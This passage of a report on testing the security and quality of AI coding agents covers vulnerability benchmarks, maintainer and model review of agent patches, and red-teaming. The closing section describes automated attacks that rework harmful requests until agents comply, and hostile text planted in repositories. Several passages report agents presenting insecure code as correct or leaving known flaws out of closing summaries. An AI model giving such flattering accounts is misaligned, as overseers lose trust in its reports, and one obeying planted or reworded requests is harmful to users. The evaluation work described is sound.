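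A model may also invent a plausible package name. If no such package exists, the installation fails. But an attacker may have published a harmful package under that name, so checking that the package exists doesn't show that it is safe. Veracode recommends composition analysis and a package firewall, which blocks packages known to be malicious, and it has a commercial interest in both. A newly published malicious package may not be on any blocklist yet, so someone still needs to check that each package the agent adds is the one the project needs.

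## Attacking the finished program with security tests

Attacking the running program can expose gaps that are hard to see in its code. In DryRun's racing game, for example, a tester could open a WebSocket connection without logging in and immediately see that the login check did not apply there.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models by attacking the programs they write. Each model must write 28 backend applications, which run on a website's server, in each of 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Security experts wrote the attacks. Some send hostile requests to the running application, and others check its database for poorly protected passwords. The same attacks work for every programming language, whereas a scanner needs rules for each one. A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that survives them all may still have a flaw that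 nobody tried to exploit. The share of programs that survive is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure.

In BaxBench, the model writes each application from scratch. In two later benchmarks, an agent works in an existing project and must add a feature that the project's developers once got wrong.

### Asking again for a feature that once had a flaw

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. One task asks for Django's function for checking passwords. Some accounts have no usable password, and the secure version runs a dummy check for them so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately for these accounts. The code worked, but an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

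1. The tester finds a change that fixed a known security flaw and added tests for it, then restores the version just before that change. In this version the feature works but has the flaw.
2. A model deletes the feature and writes a request for it that does not mention security.
3. The agent writes the feature.
4. The tester runs one set of tests to check that the feature works. A second set, which the agent has never seen, checks whether the flaw has returned.

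Wu and colleagues follow a similar design in LSCBench, the benchmark behind the importer example. They start from 150 flaws, 115 from public vulnerability records and 35 from Java applications that security experts modelled on flaws in their companies' code. Each flaw yields three tasks, 450 in all. The agent fills in the affected functions (a median of 94 lines), rewrites whole files (480 lines) or rebuilds a larger part of the project (2,480 lines). The tasks cover Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go. The functional and security tests stay hidden from the agent.

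The specifications describe only what the code must do. In one task, the agent rebuilds a service that attaches storage to a server by running a system command with values that users have stored. The specification gives the command but not how to launch it. Four of six agents passed the values as a list of separate arguments, which is safe. The other two inserted them into a shell command string, so a user could store a value that runs their own command. All six versions passed the functional tests.

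### Testing the tests

Before using a task, Wu and colleagues ran its tests on versions of the program whose correct result they knew.

| Version of the program | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with the flaw | Must pass | Must fail |
| The original with the developers' fix | Must pass | Must pass |
| The original with the fix pasted in as comments | Not used | Must fail |
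| The feature removed and nothing written | Must fail | Must fail |

The last check is necessary because an attack also fails when the feature doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by counting security tests that cannot run as failed. The untouched project still passed the security tests in eight of 762 candidate tasks, mostly because its service could not start. The team discarded those tasks. An incomplete program might still pass by accident, so the main score counts only solutions that pass both sets of tests. Of the 2,700 attempts in the main experiment, 40 passed only the security tests.

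Other studies are less strict about tests that don't finish. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run on 28 BaxBench tasks in which 10 programs did not complete all their security tests. An attack succeeded on about three of the other 18, which leaves 15 that completed and passed all their tests. The paper counts 16 programs as correct and secure, so it includes at least one that did not complete its tests.

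The check with comments addresses a fault in earlier security tests. Wu and colleagues took their public flaws from CVE-Factory, a collection that came with its own tests. Many of those tests searched the source text for a keyword or the wording of an error message instead of attacking the program, so an agent could leave the flaw in place and pass by writing the right words in a comment. For every flaw it selected from the collection, the team rewrote the tests to attack the program from outside and observe the result.

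Security tests can also reject secure code. Compagna (2026) reran SusVibes with newer agents in *Agent Security League*, for Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents. In a task from Jinja, a library for generating web pages, an agent's code correctly refused a malicious input but failed because the test required the error message to contain "Spaces are not allowed" and the agent had worded it differently. Compagna judged 21 of the original 200 tasks unfeasible because of such tests and excluded them from the scores.

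Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness when five engineers reviewed their tests. The reviewers judged that 6.5% of the security tests depended on the developers' particular fix and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. The team revised the tests and cut the benchmark from 200 tasks to 186. The upper-bound argument depends on this kind of review, because a test that rejects secure code over wording makes agents look less secure than they are.

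LSCBench's tests check behaviour, so they should be less prone to this fault. But the checks in the table show only that the developers' own fix passes. On 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one agent also passed both sets of tests, so an independently written solution can succeed there. The other 252 tasks lack this evidence, and in SWE-bench Verified the unfair tests were concentrated among the tasks that agents could not solve. Experts traced the causes of 120 failed attempts, which is some reassurance but does not replace an audit of those 252 tasks.

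The scoring program can be wrong too. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, Not Reasoning* that edge cases in the scoring had inflated some agents' security results on SusVibes.

### Most working solutions had the old flaw

Wu and colleagues published results for six agents in October 2026. The last column shows the share of the 150 flaws that each agent avoided in all three tasks while still writing working code.

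| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions, and 297 of them (72%) failed the security tests. The gap between working and secure solutions is just as wide on SusVibes. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor had the best security result, with 84.9% of solutions working and 24.0% both working and secure. Endor Labs screened out runs in which agents retrieved the published fix, while LSCBench cuts off the network and removes the project's history.

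The three-quarters insecurity rate cannot be generalised to all agent-written code, because much ordinary work involves no comparable risk. Every task concerns a feature that developers had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and long fixes when selecting public flaws.

In another respect, the scores are too generous, because the tests check only for the flaw that the developers fixed. All five security tests in a typical LSCBench task target that one flaw. An importer that keeps files inside its folder would count as secure even if a small archive could expand to fill the disk. BaxBench tests for more types of weakness, an average of 3.3 per application, but still misses some. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a model write new attacks for the BaxBench applications, and kept only those that succeeded on a vulnerable version and failed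 on a repaired one. The new tests lowered BaxBench's upper bound on security, which suggests that the experts had overlooked some flaws.

### The flaws agents almost never avoid

Pooling the six agents in LSCBench reveals large differences between types of flaw.

| Flaw | Scenarios | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses memory it has already released | 3 | 61.1% |
| User input runs as a system command | 12 | 34.7% |
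| Files end up outside the intended folder | 18 | 23.1% |
| User input changes a database command | 8 | 19.4% |
| User input runs as program code | 9 | 4.9% |
| The server fetches addresses it should refuse | 7 | 2.4% |
| Private data appears in the output | 8 | 0.7% |

The last two rows cover few scenarios, but agents attempted them many times. Only 3 of 126 attempts avoided unsafe fetching, and 1 of 144 avoided exposing private data. The rate for database commands is far below the 83.7% that Veracode's scanner passed, probably in large part because LSCBench selects cases where professional developers had failed.

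Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a protection is part of ordinary coding. Checking that a list isn't empty is part of writing a loop well, so agents often do it without thinking about attackers. Five of six agents included that check in one task from an image library. To withhold private data, however, an agent has to consider who will see the program's output.

A task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a program, illustrates the second kind. The agent had to write nine lines defining some settings, including a password. All six models marked the password for display, like the neighbouring settings, so it appeared in reports that users of the tool publish. The developers' fix changed only the markings on those settings. Claude Fable 5 checked that the new settings appeared in the report and presented this as correct.

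### Larger tasks and longer runs

Agents completed fewer tasks when they had to write more code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's functional pass rate fell from 84.0% when it filled in functions to 61.3% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Security did not decline in the same way, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 20.0% to 30.7%.

In Wu and colleagues' figures, this share fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by less for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although they write that it stayed level or rose for every model. These falls mostly reflect programs that did not work. Among working solutions, the secure share rose for five models and was nearly unchanged for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So the results give no reason to expect working code to be less secure when the task is larger.

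Longer runs did not bring more security either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and secured the most tasks, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max took about twice as many turns. These models also differ in other ways, but within a single model, secure and insecure solutions to tasks of the same size usually took about the same number of turns. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, whose secure solutions took markedly more turns on the largest tasks.

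How an agent uses its turns seems to matter more. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classified the steps in GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions to SusVibes tasks. Writing code to protect against the hidden flaw correlated with passing the security tests at 0.47, compared with 0.29 for planning against the flaw and 0.20 for testing for it. Kimi K3's 33 checks on its archive importer would not have counted as security testing, because none used a hostile file.

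### Reminding the agent about security

Wu and colleagues reran four of the models and added one sentence to every request, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | With reminder | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
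| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The sentence made a large difference for three of the four models and had almost no downside. With it, they secured about half of the tasks on memory safety and file paths, but their success rates on unsafe fetching and exposure of private data remained among the lowest.

SusVibes's task descriptions don't mention security, but in the main runs Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to follow best security practices. In those runs, 57.0% of solutions from Claude Sonnet 4 with a harness called SWE-agent worked, and 11.8% were also secure. These figures therefore don't show how the agent performs without that instruction.

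Zhao and colleagues then tried more specific help. When the agent had to pick the relevant weaknesses from a long list, the share of secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell to 50.0%. When they told it which weakness the task involved, 15.1% of solutions were secure and 55.4% worked. The security gains amount to five or six tasks and may be chance, since Compagna puts the uncertainty of a SusVibes score at 2 to 3 points. The seven-point drop in working solutions is less likely to be chance. It may come from the older model or from the extra work of choosing weaknesses, since the single sentence in LSCBench caused no such drop.

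BaxBench also has an "oracle" reminder written to match its tests, but calls it an unrealistic upper bound for prompting because an ordinary user doesn't know which attacks will come.

Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to test an agent with a request that doesn't mention security. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues defend such requests as realistic, because people who accept code without reading it often don't know which risks to mention. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* instead gives the agent explicit security requirements. Leaving security out of the request is the right way to predict what an inexperienced user will receive, but it is a poor measure of what an agent can do, since adding one sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A tester can report results from both kinds of request.

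Some tasks remain debatable even with a reminder. In one from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the server reads a file from an address that the user supplies. All six agents let it read any file on the machine, while the developers' fix allows only files in the models folder. The specification doesn't define which files are permitted. An agent should recognise that letting strangers read any file is dangerous, but it could reasonably have chosen a different limit from the developers'. The syft task is stronger evidence against the agents because the setting was plainly called a password.

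### Flaws copied from the surrounding code

Some agents did worse when filling in a function than when writing a whole module. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because agents repeat mistakes in existing code. In November, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

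The first experiment had 96 tasks. In each, the agent wrote a new backend application in a folder beside up to five finished applications that it did not need for the task. The second used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent filled a gap where the original code had once had a memory flaw. Similar code elsewhere included the necessary protection in one task of each pair but not in the other.

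| Comparison | Average change in secure solutions |
|---|---|
| Backend, insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points |
| Backend, secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points |
| Backend, insecure neighbours instead of secure ones | −7.8 points |
| C and C++, insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points |

The 3.4 and 35.4 points have different baselines, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 35.4. The second experiment has no version without similar code, because the agent needs the rest of the project to do the task. That dependence may also be why its effect is so much larger.

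The 3.4-point drop is weak evidence on its own. Each of the three agents wrote 288 programs per condition, so their drops of 2.1 to 4.5 points amount to 6 to 13 programs each. But all three agents showed a drop, and when Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the style of the existing applications, GLM 5.3's drop doubled to 9.0 points. Existing applications with flaws that did not apply to the new program had little consistent effect.

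The C and C++ result is much clearer. All five agents scored 25 to 49 points lower when the surrounding code was insecure, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 91% to 42%. Unlike LSCBench, this test checked functionality only by whether the project compiled, so code that compiled but did nothing useful could count as a secure solution. The same check applied to both versions, so the difference between them is more reliable than either percentage. The researchers also chose tasks for which very similar code existed elsewhere, so the effect is probably smaller where an agent has no such code to copy.

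A test in a clean repository is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in an old one. BaxBench's applications are written from scratch, so its scores don't reflect the influence of existing code. SusVibes and LSCBench keep the rest of a real project but do not vary how secure that code is. A company whose code contains old flaws should expect worse results than a clean test suggests, and one whose code is sound may get better results. Either company would have to run the tests in its own repository to find out.

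Prompts reduced the copying but did not stop it. With a general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every run when the similar code was secure and in 68% of runs when it was insecure. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code also narrowed the gap. But in the backend tasks, the warning also made secure examples less helpful, which suggests that the agents relied less on existing code whether or not it was secure.

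When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether their insecure C and C++ code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned the possible flaw in only 11.8% of its closing messages, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 had never mentioned it in theirs. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code in about three quarters of cases. The researchers asked about bugs only when an agent's code had failed, so the results don't show how often the question would produce false alarms about secure code.

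## Review of agent-written changes by people and by other models

Sun and colleagues had agents review their own finished code by asking whether it contained bugs. A reviewer can judge things that a test can't check. Suppose the agent that wrote the document importer also duplicated unpacking code that the project already had, altered a shared function along the way, and supported only zip archives when most users had asked for another format. Every test might still pass, but someone who knows the project could spot all three problems.

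Reviewers disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. A study that counts rejections therefore also needs to measure how often the same reviewers reject good work.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that had passed

The METR study that supplied the 27 failed issues discussed earlier was mainly about patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx, to review 296 agent patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were for the side check on failed patches. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (2025).

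The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a reason. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They had no continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that usually run on every pull request) because METR had restored old versions of the projects, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

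Mixed in with the agents' work were 47 of the human patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR used this figure to adjust the agents' scores:

adjusted score = raw acceptance rate / 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

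The adjusted maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of attempts, or 33% after adjustment. So maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the agent patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

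METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 patches, the baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these are now part of the projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the agents' adjusted scores too low.

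The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the pytest result could be due to a strict reviewer just as easily as to something about the project.

### Why the maintainers refused them

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, damage to other code or failure to solve the issue properly, and METR left a few rejections uncategorised. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly resolving the issue. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, on which GPT-5 was markedly weaker than the Claude models.

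Refusals for code quality are the most disputable, because a patch can work and still break a project's conventions. METR therefore also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Only about 15% of the human patches missed that threshold. By this measure, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so small disagreements over style don't account for the gap.

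METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench has too narrow a range of task lengths to estimate them without extrapolation.

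The evidence is weak that the gap between test scores and maintainer scores is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. For models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

METR does not conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The human patches in METR's sample of the benchmark changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results are weak evidence about larger features. The newest model tested was more than a year old by December 2026.

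### FrontierCode's written standards

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition for which maintainers wrote down their review standards once, as criteria that a program or a model can check. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on this work.

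Some of the criteria are ordinary tests, and others cover matters that tests usually leave out:

- To check the agent's own tests, the grader runs them on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on both versions would not have detected the problem.
- To check scope, it limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
- To check style and design, a judge model reads the patch against an instruction written by the maintainer.
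- If a sound solution would fail a test only because it uses a different function name, a model adapts the test.

A criterion is a blocker if the maintainer would reject a patch that fails it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted share of the available marks.

These judgments can be close. In one C++ project, the agent must create a helper called `LOG_WARNING` that prints "warning:" and sends the message to the error output, then use it for every warning. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if a later developer changes the helper to write to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. No test of the program's present behaviour would have caught this problem. The maintainer treated it as a blocker, but another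 might have accepted the patch and asked for a correction later.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

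| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

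Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score, because a patch that clears them all can still lose marks for quality. The standard may also be stricter than the one the projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the merged version had missed. Even METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted.

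Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin, a coding agent in which it has tested nearly every Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), and it trains its own series of coding models, called SWE. SWE-2, which appears to belong to that series, dropped from third place on version 1.1 of the benchmark to sixth on version 2.0, so the benchmark doesn't obviously favour Cognition's own models. The privacy of the tasks is a harder problem. Cognition withholds them to prevent contamination, but this also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench. Lu, Pan and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply this figure to false passes in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

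### Model reviewers on short programs

FrontierCode's judge model gets a maintainer's instruction for each criterion. More often, a developer gives a model only the request and asks whether the change is correct. Early results for this kind of review were poor. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by Jin and Chen, found that five models often rejected correct programs. Asking them to explain the fault and propose a fix raised their average false rejection rate from 41.9% to 60.7%.

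*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 with a planted fault.

| What the reviewer had to give | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Correct programs rejected, after label corrections |
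|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 1.0% | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 0.8% | 16.0% | 5.9% |

The last column differs so much because many of the programs labelled correct were wrong. Farrag had already discarded programs that failed the best available tests, but closer checks found faults in 79 more. Many were Java versions that mishandled very large numbers or the remainders of negative ones. A reviewer had already named the fault in most of the cases found by systematically checking the rejections.

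These 79 programs also give a better estimate of how often reviewers catch faults that nobody planted. Six reviewers gave about 474 verdicts on them. When asked for an explanation and a fix, the reviewers rejected programs labelled correct 406 times with a usable fix, and 285 of those rejections were of the 79 faulty programs. So they caught these faults about 60% of the time, compared with 99% for the planted ones. The 60% is probably too high, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in programs that a reviewer had rejected, and is likely to have missed faults that every reviewer missed. A similar estimate for the verdict-only prompt is about 40%, so the longer prompt seems to have found many more real faults, which were scored as mistakes under the original labels.

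When a reviewer correctly rejected a program with a planted fault, its proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1% of cases, and in 85.1% on the tasks with the most thorough tests. But when a reviewer rejected a program in which Farrag found no fault, 35 of 121 proposed fixes (29%) failed the tests or did not run, so applying every suggested fix automatically would break some working code.

Models differ widely in how often they reject correct work. When asked only for a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the programs labelled correct and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. These figures are from before the label corrections. Farrag also cites a study of hardware designs in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, although eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

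Test results can help a reviewer, depending on the tests. In another study that Farrag cites, five of the six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches from a coding agent when they saw the official test results. In his own experiment, showing reviewers how the program handled the examples in the request lowered false rejections by only 1.5 points. Those examples are usually easy cases that a reviewer can work out by reading.

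### Approving vulnerable changes

Short programs with a complete written requirement are easier to review than real projects, where a security flaw may depend on how several changes fit together. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 sequences of three work requests that each look like routine development. The code is safe after the first two changes, but all three together leave it open to attack. The researchers confirmed every flaw by attacking the running program, so they did not need a model or a scanner to decide which changes were vulnerable.

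They then gave the combined change to ten model reviewers and told them to review it as a senior engineer would. On average, the reviewers approved 24.8% of the vulnerable changes, with rates ranging from 9.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38.2% for a version of Grok 4.20. (An appendix gives the average as 25.8%, but its individual figures average 24.7%.) When the reviewers had access to the whole codebase, they approved 16.4%.

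Steinberg and Gal also changed the instructions for five of the reviewers, telling them to think like a security specialist trying to break in and to name a specific type of weakness if they rejected the change.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable changes approved, ordinary review | With the whole codebase | Thinking as an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
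| GPT-5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |

The new instructions helped all five reviewers, and all but GPT-5.4 gained more from them than from seeing the whole codebase. The small Gemma model did worse with the whole codebase, and Steinberg and Gal suggest that the extra code drew its attention away from the change.

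Some of this improvement may come from how the study chose the sequences. It selected them partly by the verdicts of reviewers with ordinary instructions, so the set favours changes that get past that kind of review. For the same reason, 24.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerable changes that model reviewers approve in general. An attacker who knew about the new instructions could also design changes to get past them, which the study did not test.

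The test was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the reviewers saw all three changes at once. For a team that reviews each request separately, the flaw would appear only with the third request, as part of a small and reasonable edit.

A reviewer looking for attacks might raise more false alarms, but Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms only for Gemma, which rejected 4.6% of 608 real pull requests from GitHub. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 patches contain a flaw. At these rates, Gemma would catch 44 of the flawed patches and reject 44 sound ones, or one false alarm for every flaw caught. Semgrep, at the rates Firouzi and Ghafari measured, would raise eleven. The comparison favors Gemma, because its false alarm rate comes from ordinary pull requests, while Semgrep's comes from tasks designed to elicit flaws. On Steinberg and Gal's sequences, Semgrep flagged 44% of the vulnerable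 changes. The other four reviewers may reject more sound code than Gemma does, and without their false alarm rates, their low approval rates are hard to judge.

### Writers and reviewers with the same blind spots

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over review from people, but concedes that if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the flaws that the writer tends to produce. It adds that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model may approve it anyway.

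How much this matters depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes coincide. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If both reviewers always miss the same problems, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. The same reasoning applies to a writer and a reviewer. An agent that never considers who might read a program's output will leave private data in it, and a reviewer with the same habit will approve the result.

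The available evidence doesn't directly compare how often a model catches its own family's flaws and another family's in the same code. Steinberg and Gal found that OpenAI's models and Claude models tended to catch different kinds of flaw, so reviewers from different companies complement each other. But models from different companies can still miss the same flaw. In one of 199 sequences, two Claude models and two OpenAI models all approved the same vulnerable change. If their misses were independent, their individual miss rates would produce such a case about once in 380 sequences, so this one could be chance.

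Sun and colleagues' agents usually found the flaw in their own insecure code once asked, which suggests that agents sometimes miss flaws they could recognize because they don't look for them. Having the same model review its code can therefore be worthwhile, particularly if it is told what to look for, though such a review would still have missed about a quarter to a third of these flaws.

### How much code a person can read

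A human reviewer avoids some of these shared mistakes but has limited time. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of developers as they reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People wrote all the code, but some reviewers saw parts of it labelled as AI-written. The label led them to spend more time without examining the code more closely.

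The researchers set the limit of ten minutes for 77 lines, so it is not a measured reading speed. The largest tasks in LSCBench have a median of 2,480 lines, which would take a person more than five hours to review at the same pace. The reviewer would also need some knowledge of the surrounding project. An agent can write several changes of that size in a day.

A team could have people read only the changes that a model reviewer flags. Each automatic review costs around a tenth of a cent, and at Gemma's false alarm rate, people would read about one in 20 sound changes. But they would never see the vulnerable changes that the model approved, and Gemma approved 12% of them in Steinberg and Gal's test. They would also miss most of what METR's maintainers objected to, because a security review isn't meant to catch clumsy patches or solutions to the wrong problem.

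## Red-teaming with harmful requests and hostile repository text

Red-teamers play the attacker to find out how an agent responds to attempted misuse, which reviewing its patches doesn't show. In one exercise, the user asks the agent for something harmful, and the agent should refuse. In the other, the user is honest, but a stranger has planted something hostile in the material the agent works with, such as a repository file or an issue comment. Refusing is then only a partial success, because the user still needs the work done. Ideally the agent finishes the task, ignores the planted material and warns the user about it.

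The steps are the same in both exercises.

| Step | The user asks for harm | The material is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome to prevent | The agent deletes a protected file. | A password leaves the machine. |
| Set up an isolated environment | A disposable container holds a dummy file. | A container holds a copy of a real project with the hostile material added, a dummy password and a stand-in for the attacker's server. |
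| Make the attempt | The tester asks for the deletion, first plainly and then in other ways. | The tester gives the agent an ordinary task. |
| Check what happened | Does the file still exist? | Did the password reach the server? Did the agent finish the task and warn the user? |

The result is an attack success rate. Some testers count each message to the agent as an attempt, while others count a whole scenario as one attempt, so two published rates may not be comparable.

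### Asking for harm

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) automates the attacker's side of the first exercise with another agent, built on a small OpenAI model. Given a description of a harmful outcome, the agent looks up its most similar past successes. It then sends the target a request, sometimes after reworking it with one of several published attack methods. After each try, a script checks the container for evidence that the harm occurred, and the agent uses the result to plan its next step, up to a limit of 35 steps.

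The main test has 810 requests covering 27 kinds of risky action. Guo and colleagues ran it on three research agents and two commercial code editors.

| Target | Plain request: carried out | Plain request: refused | RedCodeAgent: carried out | RedCodeAgent: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 14.7% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 3.0% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 0.1% |
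| Cursor | 62.6% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 4.1% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 5.9% | 69.9% | 4.3% |

Four of the five targets carried out most of the requests without any persuasion. The fifth, MetaGPT, had a low success rate, more from lack of skill than from caution. It refused only 2.5% of the plain requests, and in most of its runs it tried and failed.

RedCodeAgent made a bigger difference where the target had usually refused. In a separate set of 160 malware requests, OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of the plain requests and complied with 9%. It complied with 59% when RedCodeAgent attacked it. A judge model graded the resulting programs, so these figures are less certain than those from the container checks.

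The older attack methods often backfired. In the main test on OpenCodeInterpreter, all five that Guo and colleagues tried once per request did worse than simply asking, although three of them did better on the malware requests. These methods were designed to get forbidden text out of a chatbot, but a coding agent must also produce code that works, and a garbled request makes that harder. Of the 810 cases, RedCodeAgent succeeded in 82 where every other method failed. The targets are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

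### Why refusals are the wrong thing to count

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents with risky operations from the same benchmark. They first asked for each operation directly. A model then presented the same operation as a step in routine engineering work, such as testing or debugging, and revised the request if the first version failed. The test is execution-grounded, meaning that success is judged only by evidence from the container, such as the commands that ran and the files that changed, and not by the agent's own account.

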